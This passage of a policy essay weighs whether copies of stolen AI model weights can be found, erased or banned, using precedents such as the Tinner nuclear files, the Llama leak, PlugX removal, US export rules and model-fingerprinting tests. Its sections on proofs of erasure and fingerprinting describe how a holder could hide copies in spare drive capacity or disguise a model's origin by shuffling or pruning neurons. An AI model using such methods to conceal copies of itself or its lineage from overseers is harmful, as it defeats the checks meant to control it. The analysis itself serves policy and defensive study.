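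Sargent, Marrone and colleagues (2020) made a more careful estimate for the research organisation RAND in *Tracking and Disrupting the Illicit Antiquities Trade with Open Source Data*. They combined sales records and online listings with other evidence, including interviews about smuggling in Iraq and Türkiye, and concluded that the whole market they could observe, legal and illegal, was worth at most a few hundred million dollars a year. A quarter of the lots at auction did not sell, which is hard to reconcile with billions of dollars of unmet demand. These details appear in IADAA's *Evidence by Theme* (2020), a set of quotations chosen by an association of antiquities dealers, who have an interest in a low estimate. But Yates and Brodie, who criticise the trade, also rely on the RAND estimate, along with a European study that put sales within Europe at €64 million to €318 million a year.

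Neither study measured the illicit trade separately, and private sales are the hardest to see. RAND's interviewees also described buyers in Iran, Türkiye and the Gulf who paid about as much as Western buyers for ordinary pieces. A European import ban has no effect on those sales.

### Forged papers, hidden sales and old stock

A dealer without papers can invent a history, as Schultz did. According to a 2016 court filing that Brodie describes, the New York dealer Nancy Wiener and a partner paid a supplier in Thailand $250,000 in 2008 for an eleventh-century Cambodian statue of Shiva. Wiener told Sotheby's that she had bought it around 1968 from Spink, a London firm that used to deal in Asian art. The Sotheby's catalogue listed the statue's history as "Private English collection, acquired 1960s", and it sold in 2011 for $578,500. Spink never published full illustrated catalogues of its stock,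 so a claim to have bought something there is very hard to disprove. Between 2001 and 2011, Sotheby's offered 16 Cambodian lots for which the only checkable history was Spink's name and a date.

Sellers can also be vague about where an object came from. Until 1991, Sotheby's catalogues regularly attributed Maya objects to the Petén, an area mostly in northern Guatemala. That year the United States restricted imports from the Guatemalan Petén, and the archaeologist Elizabeth Gilgan found that the catalogues then switched almost entirely to "Lowlands".

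Other objects never reach a public sale. Looting in Syria increased enormously after 2011, but Brodie and Manivet found no rise in undocumented Syrian seals at the two auction houses. They suspect that sellers went to less visible markets. An owner can also leave an object for years in a free port, a warehouse zone where goods can be stored without import duty. Gill and Chippindale note in *From Boston to Rome* that Medici's Geneva storerooms were in one. Importers now need EU papers to put an object into a free zone in the EU, but Geneva is outside the EU.

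A ban with a cut-off date does not stop the sale of older loot. The 2003 resolution does not cover an object that left Iraq in 1985, so the seller of a more recent find has a reason to say it left then too. *Mapping the Supply* (2015) counted 60 antiquities at Christie's in 2013 with no recorded history before 1970, including 27 with none before 1990. By 2015, Christie's was publicly using later cut-offs than the museums. Depending on the country, it wanted proof that an object had left by the start of a war, the date of an agreement with the United States, or 2000.

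The bans also affect honest owners who lack papers. Dealers rarely have to keep records for more than ten years, and private buyers don't have to keep any. JournalCHC, which is sympathetic to collectors, refers to millions of lawfully owned antiquities without papers. Nobody has counted them, but there must be many.

### Whether strict laws discourage excavation

Some museum directors and legal scholars object to strict heritage laws themselves, including the ownership laws that trade bans help to enforce. Many countries once let foreign expeditions keep a share of what they found, which gave museums a reason to pay for digs. These critics argue that a state that claims every find will get fewer excavations, and may lose more to looters as a result.

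The obvious test is to count major discoveries in each country before and after it passed its law. A fall would fit the claim but could have other causes. Archaeologists tended to dig the most conspicuous sites first. Many countries passed their laws around the time of independence or war, which would have disrupted foreign expeditions anyway. Modern excavators also work more slowly and publish results that don't make lists of famous finds. A convincing study would compare similar countries that passed their laws at different times, and would count excavations as well as major discoveries.

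A before-and-after comparison also leaves out what would have happened without the law. In response to a writer who thought strong export controls had failed, Brodie (2005) argued that the situation might have been far worse without them. This is reasonable, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any policy. Brodie also noted that researchers disagree about how well regulation works on other illegal trades, such as drugs and natural resources, and that much depends on the particular trade.

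### Diamonds that lose their origin

Diamonds are an example of goods that sellers can mix or rework. Governments launched the Kimberley Process in 2003 to stop rebel armies from paying for wars with rough diamonds, as they had in Angola and Sierra Leone. Each shipment of rough stones must travel in a sealed container with a government certificate, and members may trade rough stones only with one another.

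A Kimberley Process certificate covers a parcel of rough diamonds, not each stone. Once a trader has combined stones from several countries, even experts usually can't sort them by origin, and the scheme allows certificates for mixed parcels. When the scheme suspended exports from the Central African Republic in 2013, after rebels seized power there, smugglers took diamonds into neighbouring countries such as Cameroon. Dealers there could mix them with local diamonds and get them certified.

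The scheme also requires no certificate for polished stones. American sanctions had a similar gap. In 2022, the United States banned Russian diamonds, but its customs rules treated a Russian stone as Indian if it was cut in India, where most of the world's diamonds are polished. The United States and its allies extended their bans to Russian stones polished elsewhere only in 2024, starting with the larger ones. A ban on AI models by origin would need an equivalent rule for models derived from the banned ones.

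An antiquity is easier to track than a diamond because altering it to hide its origin would destroy its value. Even so, a trade ban mainly affects the open market. It makes undocumented objects harder to sell to museums and at auction, and probably lowers what careful buyers will pay, at least where courts punish people who ignore it. It may also make some holders more willing to bargain, since they lose less by giving up an object they can't sell. But a ban does not by itself return objects to their country of origin. The Thracian mask, for example, is presumably still in London.

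## What changes when the thing can be copied

If police recovered nineteen of twenty looted vases, the state of origin would have nineteen more vases, and most officials would call that a triumph.

Deleting most of the copies of a dangerous AI model may achieve very little. If twenty people hold copies and police delete nineteen, the twentieth person can still run the model and could replace all nineteen copies in about a week over a one-gigabit connection.

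### The chance of destroying every copy

Suppose n copies exist, and the police find and destroy each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they destroy all of them is p^n.

| Copies (n) | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

Finding 95 per cent of anything hidden would be remarkable police work. But if there were 100 copies and the police had a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, they would leave five in circulation on average and find all 100 only about once in 170 attempts. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, they would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each copy.

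In practice, the police would rarely know n, the total number of copies. If they have destroyed 19, they may have missed one or 171, and their records would look the same either way. They also can't work out p, the chance of finding any given copy, without knowing how many they missed. Nobody knows what share of looted antiquities has been recovered, for the same reason, but the recovered ones are still worth having.

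Using an average for n can mislead. Suppose a thief is equally likely to have kept the only copy or to have spread 100. The average is about 50 copies, which at p = 0.95 suggests a 7 or 8 per cent chance of success. The real chance is about 48 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the case with one copy. A state that doesn't know how far a file has spread should therefore act as if it is still early, because that is when recovery could work.

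Recoveries of different copies are unlikely to be independent. If 100 people downloaded the model from one server, its log might identify all of them. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the log is complete and that the police can act on it everywhere, there is a 95 per cent chance of recovering all 100 copies. If each copy had an independent 95 per cent chance of being recovered, the chance of recovering all 100 would be 0.6 per cent.

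The first raid warns everyone else who holds a copy, which makes the remaining copies harder to find. A copy that someone has deliberately hidden is also harder to find than one left on an office server. If the police have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 copies, they have a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. If they instead have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each of 99 carelessly kept copies but only a 10 per cent chance of finding one hidden copy, the average is still 99 per cent, but their chance of destroying them all falls to 9 per cent.

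Deleting some copies still helps because it leaves fewer people who could misuse the model or pass it on. Deleting a copy in a large data centre matters more than deleting one held by somebody without the chips to run it. But the state gets most of what it wants only if it destroys every copy that someone able to use the model could obtain.

### The Tinner files

Switzerland once tried to destroy every copy of a set of dangerous files but missed some, even though it controlled the buildings, the computers and the police.

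Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco supplied centrifuge parts to Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Swiss investigators seized the family's files in 2004. According to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008), the encrypted files contained nuclear weapon designs that were smaller and more sophisticated than one Khan had sold to Libya. The Swiss had no weapons experts, so in 2006 they asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help. The US government learned of the designs from the IAEA and began asking for the files that spring.

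The CIA may already have had the weapon designs. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Attacke auf libertären Redner in Zürich hat ein politisches Nachspiel* (2019), a newspaper edition with a long investigation of the affair, reports that in June 2003 one CIA team met Marco Tinner at a hotel in Liechtenstein while another broke into his house and spent two hours copying everything on his computers, including the designs. Albright believed that the Tinners, who went on to work for the CIA, had not told it about the designs, but if this account is right, the CIA had them anyway.

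In July 2006, the US Attorney General, Alberto Gonzales, asked the Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, to hand over the files and drop the case against the family. Blocher did not want to give Swiss evidence to another government. A year later he went back to Washington and offered instead that Switzerland would destroy the material itself, and the Americans accepted.

The Swiss cabinet issued the order on 14 November 2007, using emergency powers. It covered everything investigators had seized from the Tinners, including all copies. In February 2008, senior police officers shredded about 30,000 documents, and vans carried 1.9 tonnes of paper, smashed computers and other evidence to an incinerator on the edge of Bern. The head of the CIA's Geneva station watched. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* puts the digital part at about 900,000 files, or 500 gigabytes,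 on more than 80 drives. Albright's 2008 report had mentioned only "over 1,000 megabytes". The larger figure is one-eighth the size of the four-terabyte model file in the California example.

On 16 December 2008, a Swiss federal prosecutor came across 39 folders in his own office's archive. They included 103 pages of nuclear weapon designs, or 58 without the duplicates. The *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) of the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte, the Swiss parliament's oversight committees, explains how they got there. When the federal police finished their report on the Tinners in May 2006, they copied it and its attachments for their own use and offered the prosecutors a set. The prosecutors accepted, since it saved them the photocopying. They put the folders in the archive because they were short of space, and then forgot about them.

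The destruction team had also missed copies that two federal courts had received during appeals. The oversight committee thought the official in charge should have checked systematically where people had made, sent and stored copies. Albright and Rietz add that the secrecy of the order made the search harder, presumably because the team could not ask the clerks who knew where things were.

Finding the folders started a fight inside the Swiss government. The cabinet hoped that the IAEA would take the designs, but the agency declined. According to the Département fédéral de justice et police's *Affaire Tinner* (2009), the cabinet then had to destroy them or give them to one of the five recognised nuclear powers, and it chose destruction, partly for reasons of sovereignty. The examining magistrate wanted the designs as evidence. In July 2009, he arrived at the federal police offices with a search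 warrant and seven armed officers to get the key to the storeroom. The most senior federal policeman present sat on the safe that held the key.

The government eventually agreed to wait for the trial. In September 2012, a court convicted all three Tinners under a plea bargain. In March 2013, about nine years after investigators had seized the originals, officials destroyed the copies in front of IAEA representatives. The only exceptions were a few papers on uranium enrichment that the agency had asked to keep. The cabinet (Conseil fédéral) announced in *Après l’entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013) that no document covered by its orders remained in Switzerland.

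A Swiss cabinet order could not guarantee the destruction of every copy, because Swiss investigators had shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA, none of whom had to obey it. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* mentions reports that investigators had found the same weapon design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people must have received the designs, and asked how anyone could recover them without knowing who those people were. In 2012, Albright and Rietz wrote that the Tinners might still have hidden copies.

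The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland confirmed in *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011) that none of the seized drives or forensic images (exact copies made for investigators) survived the operation, and that some files were lost for good. This probably hindered the prosecution more than it hindered anyone trying to get a bomb.

Some people suspect that the destruction was meant to hurt the prosecution. A diplomat told Crail that if Swiss banks could protect billions, the Swiss "can guard a few CDs", and suspected that the real aim was to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. If so, the Swiss case is a poor test of how well a government can stop a weapon design from spreading. But whatever the reason, the officials had orders to destroy every copy, and they overlooked 39 folders in the prosecutors' own building.

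Weights would be harder to contain than these designs. An IAEA expert who examined the 103 pages said they did not contain everything needed to build a weapon. A builder would also have needed uranium or plutonium, which governments can count and guard. Someone with a complete set of weights needs only chips and widely available software to run them.

### Hard drives, gun files and Llama

In the summer of 2013, the British government demanded that The Guardian surrender or destroy the secret files it had received from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, had already told officials that other copies existed abroad. According to IBTimes UK's *Guardian Releases Footage of Editors Destroying Edward Snowden Hard Drives*, the newspaper gave in after the government threatened it with an injunction. On 20 July, its journalists used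 angle grinders and drills to destroy the computers in the basement while two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched.

The Intercept (2015) says the technicians had the journalists destroy parts of the keyboards, trackpad controllers and processors as well as the drives, perhaps because small chips all over a computer can hold data. Rusbridger said that copies of the files remained intact in Brazil and the United States. The Irish Times' *Guardian reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files* notes that the Guardian published a story about American funding of GCHQ twelve days after the destruction. Destroying the London copy had some value, because it left one fewer for a foreign spy to steal, but it did not stop the reporting.

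American officials faced many more copies that May, when Defense Distributed, a group led by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printing a working pistol. On 8 May, a few days after the release, the State Department ordered Wilson to take them down. It relied on the law that controls exports of weapons and related technical data, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Wilson complied, but people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in the first two days. Popular Science (2013) found copies on Mega, a file host based in New Zealand, and on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The Pirate Bay said in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine that it had never removed anything under outside pressure.

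Some of those 100,000 downloads must have been repeats, and many people have surely deleted theirs. If all of them had survived, police would have had an even chance of destroying every one only if their chance of missing any given copy was about one in 144,000.

The closest precedent for AI models is the leak of Meta's first Llama model in 2023. Meta announced the model on 24 February and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents. Torrent users download pieces of a file directly from one another, so there is no central server to seize and no complete log of who has the file. That June, two US senators complained in a letter to Meta that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator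 Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Nobody seems to have published a credible count of the copies. In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2, a better model, for almost anyone to download.

### What a proof of erasure can show

If the holder of a stolen model agrees to delete it, an inspector could watch the holder shred the drives. If the holder wants to keep the drives, or the inspector can't fully trust what the computer displays, they could instead use a cryptographic method called a proof of secure erasure. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed one for small devices in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*.

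On a server, the method would work roughly as follows. The inspector establishes how much storage the machine has and disconnects it from every other machine. She then fills all of the storage with random data, which can't be compressed. Then she sends a short secret key, and the machine has to reply with a code computed from the key and all of the random data. Because the key comes last, the machine can't compute the code as the data arrives and then discard the data. If four terabytes of weights are still on the machine, it has no room for four terabytes of the random data, and its code will be wrong.

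Filling a server's 100 terabytes of storage over a one-gigabit connection would take more than nine days, though an inspector on site could use a faster link, and later versions of the method require her to send much less data. It is harder to know how much storage the server has. Solid-state drives usually contain at least 7 per cent more memory than their stated capacity, to replace parts that wear out. If the holder can modify the drives' internal software, the extra memory across 100 terabytes is enough to hide a four-terabyte model from an inspector who relies on the stated capacity.

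A successful test shows that the holder has overwritten this particular memory, but it can't rule out other copies. If two holders have identical servers and one also keeps a spare copy on a drive in a drawer, both will pass the test with the same answers, so no improvement to the test could tell them apart. Evidence about a spare copy has to come from somewhere else, such as witnesses, network records or a search of the building.

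For this reason, a proof of erasure is most useful when somebody trustworthy has controlled the machine from the start. The withdrawn American rule would have limited how fast data could leave the interfaces around exported weights. At a quarter of a megabyte per second, about 0.3 terabytes could leave in two weeks, less than a tenth of the file. If the host then erased its machines and passed the test, the exporter could be fairly confident that no complete copy had got out over the network. Nobody could be that confident about weights that had spent two weeks on a thief's server.

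### Deleting files on someone else's computer

If a holder refuses to cooperate, a government might try to break into the machine storing the weights and delete them. Police have remotely deleted files from thousands of computers whose owners had not asked them to, most recently in the campaign against the PlugX malware.

Hackers working for China had used versions of the PlugX malware for years to spy on infected computers. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an internet address from which one version received its commands. Tens of thousands of infected machines around the world contacted the address every day. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have tried to clean them all at once, but it left that choice to each country's officials because it had no authority over computers in other countries.

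French police began deleting the PlugX malware in July 2024, shortly before the Paris Olympics, and Europol helped bring in other countries. Sekoia later reported that ten countries had taken part and that the operation had sent deletion commands to about 5,500 internet addresses. The FBI used the same command under nine court warrants, the first from August 2024. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks, all in the United States.

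The PlugX operations are a good precedent for getting permission but a poor one for removing weights. The infected computers were already checking for remote commands, and their owners did not want the malware. A stolen model has no deletion command, and its holder wants to keep it, so a government would first have to break in. If it then deleted the file, the holder would notice and could restore it from a backup. Even the PlugX operations missed copies on infected USB drives that were not plugged in.

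A government that deletes weights abroad without permission may also break international law. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes how states disagree about this. France and the 55 members of the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another state's territory violates its sovereignty. Most Western governments accept that there is a rule against violating sovereignty, but look for physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government when deciding whether it has been broken. Britain doesn't accept that such a rule exists yet for cyber operations, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

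Under the middle position, deleting stolen weights could be unlawful even though stealing them was not. A spy agency that copies a model causes no damage, and the developer's computers go on working as before, so Kurosaki concludes that the theft falls outside the rule. But if the victim's government then breaks into the spy agency's server and deletes the model, a service that depends on it may stop working, which looks more like a loss of function.

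The victim's government could try to justify the deletion as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in response to another state's breach. It must first show that a breach occurred. Kurosaki points out that the United States and Britain kept their legal positions loose so that their spies could work in foreign networks, which leaves them without a clear basis for calling the theft of weights unlawful. They could still use sanctions and indictments, or plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger. A countermeasure is even harder to justify if a criminal gang holds the weights, because the state where the server is located may have done nothing wrong.

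Even close partners can object to operations on their territory. After the CIA copied Marco Tinner's computers, Swiss prosecutors wanted to charge the six agents involved. The cabinet blocked the case in August 2007, after US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had warned the Swiss foreign minister that a public trial would damage relations.

If the host government consents, that solves the legal problem, because its own police can do the deleting under its own law, as in the PlugX operations. But police who know where the server is can usually seize it, which also gives them its logs and a chance to find out who else has the file. Remote deletion with consent is therefore most useful when there are too many machines to visit or when an hour's delay would matter.

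### How long stolen weights keep their lead

New Zealand waited 36 years to get the Maori panels back, and they were still as important to Te Āti Awa as when the wait began. A stolen AI model loses most of its advantage much sooner, because other developers catch up and some publish their weights.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The second figure may be the better guide now that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Both estimates depend on benchmarks, which developers can train their models to do well on, so the real gap may be longer. A thief who takes a model before its release also gains the time the developer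 would have spent testing it.

If the developer's lead is seven months, a lawsuit as long as the 18-month dispute over the Cleveland bronze would end almost a year after anyone could download an equally good model. Freezing the only server that holds the copy within a week would preserve nearly all of that lead. Destroying every copy is unlikely once the model has spread, but even an incomplete clean-up could be worthwhile if it kept the model away from the most capable holders for those seven months.

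A stolen model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after open models catch up with it in general ability. Once an open model can give the same help, though, chasing the stolen copy no longer makes anyone much safer. The estimates measure general ability, and open models may take longer to match a stolen one at the particular task that worries the state, especially if their developers deliberately leave dangerous material out of the training data. The state would then have reason to keep looking for copies well after the seven months were over.

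## Applying provenance rules to AI models

A state that can't destroy the foreign copies of an AI model could still make it illegal to use, sell or host them, or to deal in models built from them. Companies that do business with that state would have a reason to avoid the model, much as museums avoid the Thracian mask. The United States already has a similar rule for other exports, and it applies to people in other countries as well as to Americans.

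### Export rules that follow an item abroad

US export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country. If a German company buys a controlled American machine and later sells it to a company in India, the German company may need an American licence for the second sale, called a re-export. Exporting a foreign-made product can also require an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value (the threshold for most destinations), or if its maker used certain American technology or equipment.

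General Prohibition 10, the last in BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, goes further by forbidding anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service a controlled item that they know was exported in violation of the rules. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. Suppose weights were covered, and a hosting company in Singapore rented a server to whoever took the California file. The company would break no American rule while it knew nothing, but once BIS told it what the file was, it could no longer lawfully store it. A good-faith buyer who was told the same thing would have to stop using a model he had paid for.

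BIS used to apply this rule mainly to companies that had confessed to an illegal export and needed permission to deal with the goods again, according to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* by Lichtenbaum (2025), who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia without a licence, which eventually named hundreds of planes. Mechanics and fuel suppliers anywhere in the world who serviced a listed plane could no longer claim they didn't know about the apparent violation. Russian airlines still kept flying many of the planes within Russia.

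In May 2025, BIS applied the same idea to chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) named three of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and warned that using them without authorisation could lead to fines or prison. BIS reasoned that the chips' makers had probably used American software or equipment, and so had probably needed licences. A user could avoid the risk by getting the supplier to confirm that BIS had authorised the chip's production and delivery. BIS promised not to pursue people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

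BIS's first press release described any use of these chips anywhere in the world as a violation, but the agency softened the wording within days. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law, so companies with business in both countries risked breaking one country's rules by following the other's. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials also told industry groups that even updating software that supports an Ascend chip would count as servicing the chip. He finds the legal basis for this unclear.

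BIS could treat a stolen model the same way, by publishing its name and the hash of its file. Large cloud companies would probably delete any copies they found. But General Prohibition 10 applies only if the export broke a rule. It isn't clear that sending weights abroad currently breaks one, because BIS isn't enforcing the January 2025 rule that covered them.

The directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 was instead a letter telling the company that it needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented and notes that one of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn it. Because such a letter is addressed to one company, it may not make a thief's export a violation. American export rules also generally exclude published software and technology, so a model might no longer be covered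 once it was on a public website.

A derivative model is harder to cover because it is a new file, often made abroad. The January 2025 rule applied to some foreign-made derivatives and limited how much further training an exempt model could have. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, a developer who started from published weights stayed exempt if the added training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

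A ban on models descended from stolen weights would need a limit, so that it stopped applying once a model had changed enough. Otherwise, it would still cover a model whose developer had used the stolen weights only as a starting point years earlier. But a holder could train a model past any limit, and further training would not necessarily remove a dangerous ability.

### Teeth, files and the border

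The United States could also try to stop a banned model from entering the country. Under a 1930 law, the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, can exclude imported "articles" that infringe American patents. A dispute over dental braces tested whether a digital file counts as an article.

ClearCorrect made clear plastic aligners that straighten teeth. It scanned patients' teeth in the United States and sent the scans to its affiliate in Pakistan, which designed a digital model for each step of treatment. The affiliate sent the digital models to Houston over the internet, and ClearCorrect 3D-printed the aligners there. Align Technology, which makes the competing Invisalign braces, complained that this infringed its patents. The ITC ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital models.

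In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, overturned the order by two votes to one. The majority concluded from old dictionaries and the rest of the statute that "articles" are material things. The ITC enforces the statute partly by having customs officers seize goods or turn them away at ports, and officers can't do either to a transmission. Judge Newman dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop unfair competition from imports of every kind, including kinds nobody could foresee in 1930.

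Under the ruling, the legal treatment of model weights depends on whether they are on a physical object, much as it did for the trading code that Aleynikov uploaded and Agrawal printed. The ITC could probably exclude a hard drive containing an infringing model, but not the same model sent as a download. The court was interpreting one statute, however, and Congress could pass another that covers files.

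In June 2024, the Commerce Department used its separate powers over foreign information technology to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The ban had a good chance of working because antivirus software is of little use without constant updates, and the same order stopped Kaspersky from supplying them. But someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them without updates from the developer.

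### Bans on models from one country

Governments have so far restricted AI models based on where they were developed, regardless of whether anyone exported them illegally. Australia and Taiwan barred their government agencies from using products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. That year, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make importing Chinese AI technology a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but it made little progress. Discussion of a wider ban resumed in the summer of 2026, and Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) mocked both the idea and the restrictions that Anthropic supported instead.

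The most detailed proposal came from two Republican committee chairmen in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, by the committees' figures, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models, and Airbnb used one to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts every day.

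*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want a standard for establishing where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product. A ban on wrongly exported weights would need both the standard and the bill of materials.

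Smalley reports that the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this on what happened with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. For AI models, the chairmen write only that replacing derivatives "can take months of work". DoorDash told them it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately.

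So the estimate of years seems too long for a company that knows which models it runs. It is more plausible for the whole economy, because someone would first have to find the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending records are of little use for identifying who uses the models. An engineer can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy.

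### Whether weights are speech

A ban on publishing or downloading weights would also face a First Amendment objection in the United States, because weights might count as protected speech.

Courts came close to settling a similar question in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code was speech. It struck down the licensing rules because officials could refuse or delay a licence without clear standards or prompt review by a judge. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

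Bernstein wrote his code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody writes model weights or can read a trillion of them. But researchers do study published weights to learn how models work, and a developer who publishes them is sharing the result of research. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what a model writes is speech, but even if he is right, the weights that produce it might not be speech.

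A ban limited to stolen weights would be easier to defend than a rule requiring a licence to publish, since it would depend on how someone got the file rather than on what it contains. But courts might not enforce even this ban against everyone. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had taken no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A website that reposted stolen weights could try the same defence. A judge could reasonably reject it on the grounds that a hacking tool, unlike the phone call, doesn't inform the public, but no court has ruled on this for weights.

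The president's main emergency-powers law, the basis for most American sanctions, also excludes "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. If model weights count as informational materials, a ban on them would need a different legal basis.

### The Chinese model inside Cursor

Cursor is a popular program for writing software with AI, made by the American company Anysphere. In March 2026, Anysphere launched a coding model called Composer 2 and described it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". It did not mention in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

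A developer who posts as Fynn identified the Chinese model underlying Cursor's Composer 2 within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program that displayed it and found the model's name in plain text. The House committees also credit an independent developer. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees, who may have confirmed what Fynn had found.

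Cursor then confirmed it. Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model had gone into the base model, eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. The rest went into Cursor's own training, which began with further training on a large collection of mostly code and continued with practice on coding tasks, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

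Nobody seems to have broken the law. Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, and Moonshot had published the weights for people to build on. But Cursor's users could not have known they were using a Chinese model, and a customer with a rule against Chinese models would have broken it unknowingly. Whether Composer 2 should count as a Chinese model is also unclear. If a ban used the 25 per cent threshold that export rules use for American parts, and measured it in computing, Composer 2 would be almost exactly at the threshold.

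Fynn only had to read a label. A company hiding a stolen model would remove the label, so an inspector would have to examine the model itself.

### How to tell where a model came from

An inspector could use four kinds of model fingerprint. They differ mainly in how much access the inspector needs.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the weights | Both weight files | Pruning and heavy retraining can hide the resemblance |
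| Comparing internal activity | Both models, running on the same inputs | The holder has to give access to the model |
| Planted triggers | Only the ability to ask questions | The developer must plant them before the model leaves |
| Statistical tests on answers | Usually the probability the model gives to each word | Many hosts don't reveal these probabilities |

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) describes one of the clearest tests of whether two models were trained separately. It relies on the neurons in a layer having no natural order. If someone shuffles them and rewires their connections to match, the model gives the same answers. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so the 12th neuron in one has no special relationship to the 12th neuron in the other. In a fine-tuned copy, the 12th neuron is still recognisably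 the same as the 12th neuron in the original.

To run the test, an inspector measures how similar the matching neurons in the two models are. She then shuffles one model's neurons at random, measures again, and repeats this T times. If k of the shuffled versions score at least as well as the real order, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

This is the chance that two unrelated models would score so well by luck. If none of 999 shuffles scores as well as the real order, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including pairs where one model had received extensive further training.

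A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the model's neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which first pairs up neurons by how they respond to the same inputs. It detected that Meta had made one of its small Llama models by cutting down a larger one. Unlike the first test, it has no guaranteed error rate, although it worked well in their experiments.

Simpler comparisons of weights do worse after compression. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests several methods on models that their developers had fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or merged. Pruning removes some of a model's weights, and merging blends the weights of two or more models. After pruning, a direct comparison of the weights showed almost no similarity between parent and child. A more robust comparison of weights scored below 0.58 in every case, on a scale where 1 is a perfect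 match. The paper's own method, which follows a model's internal computation, scored close to 1 for every fine-tuned model.

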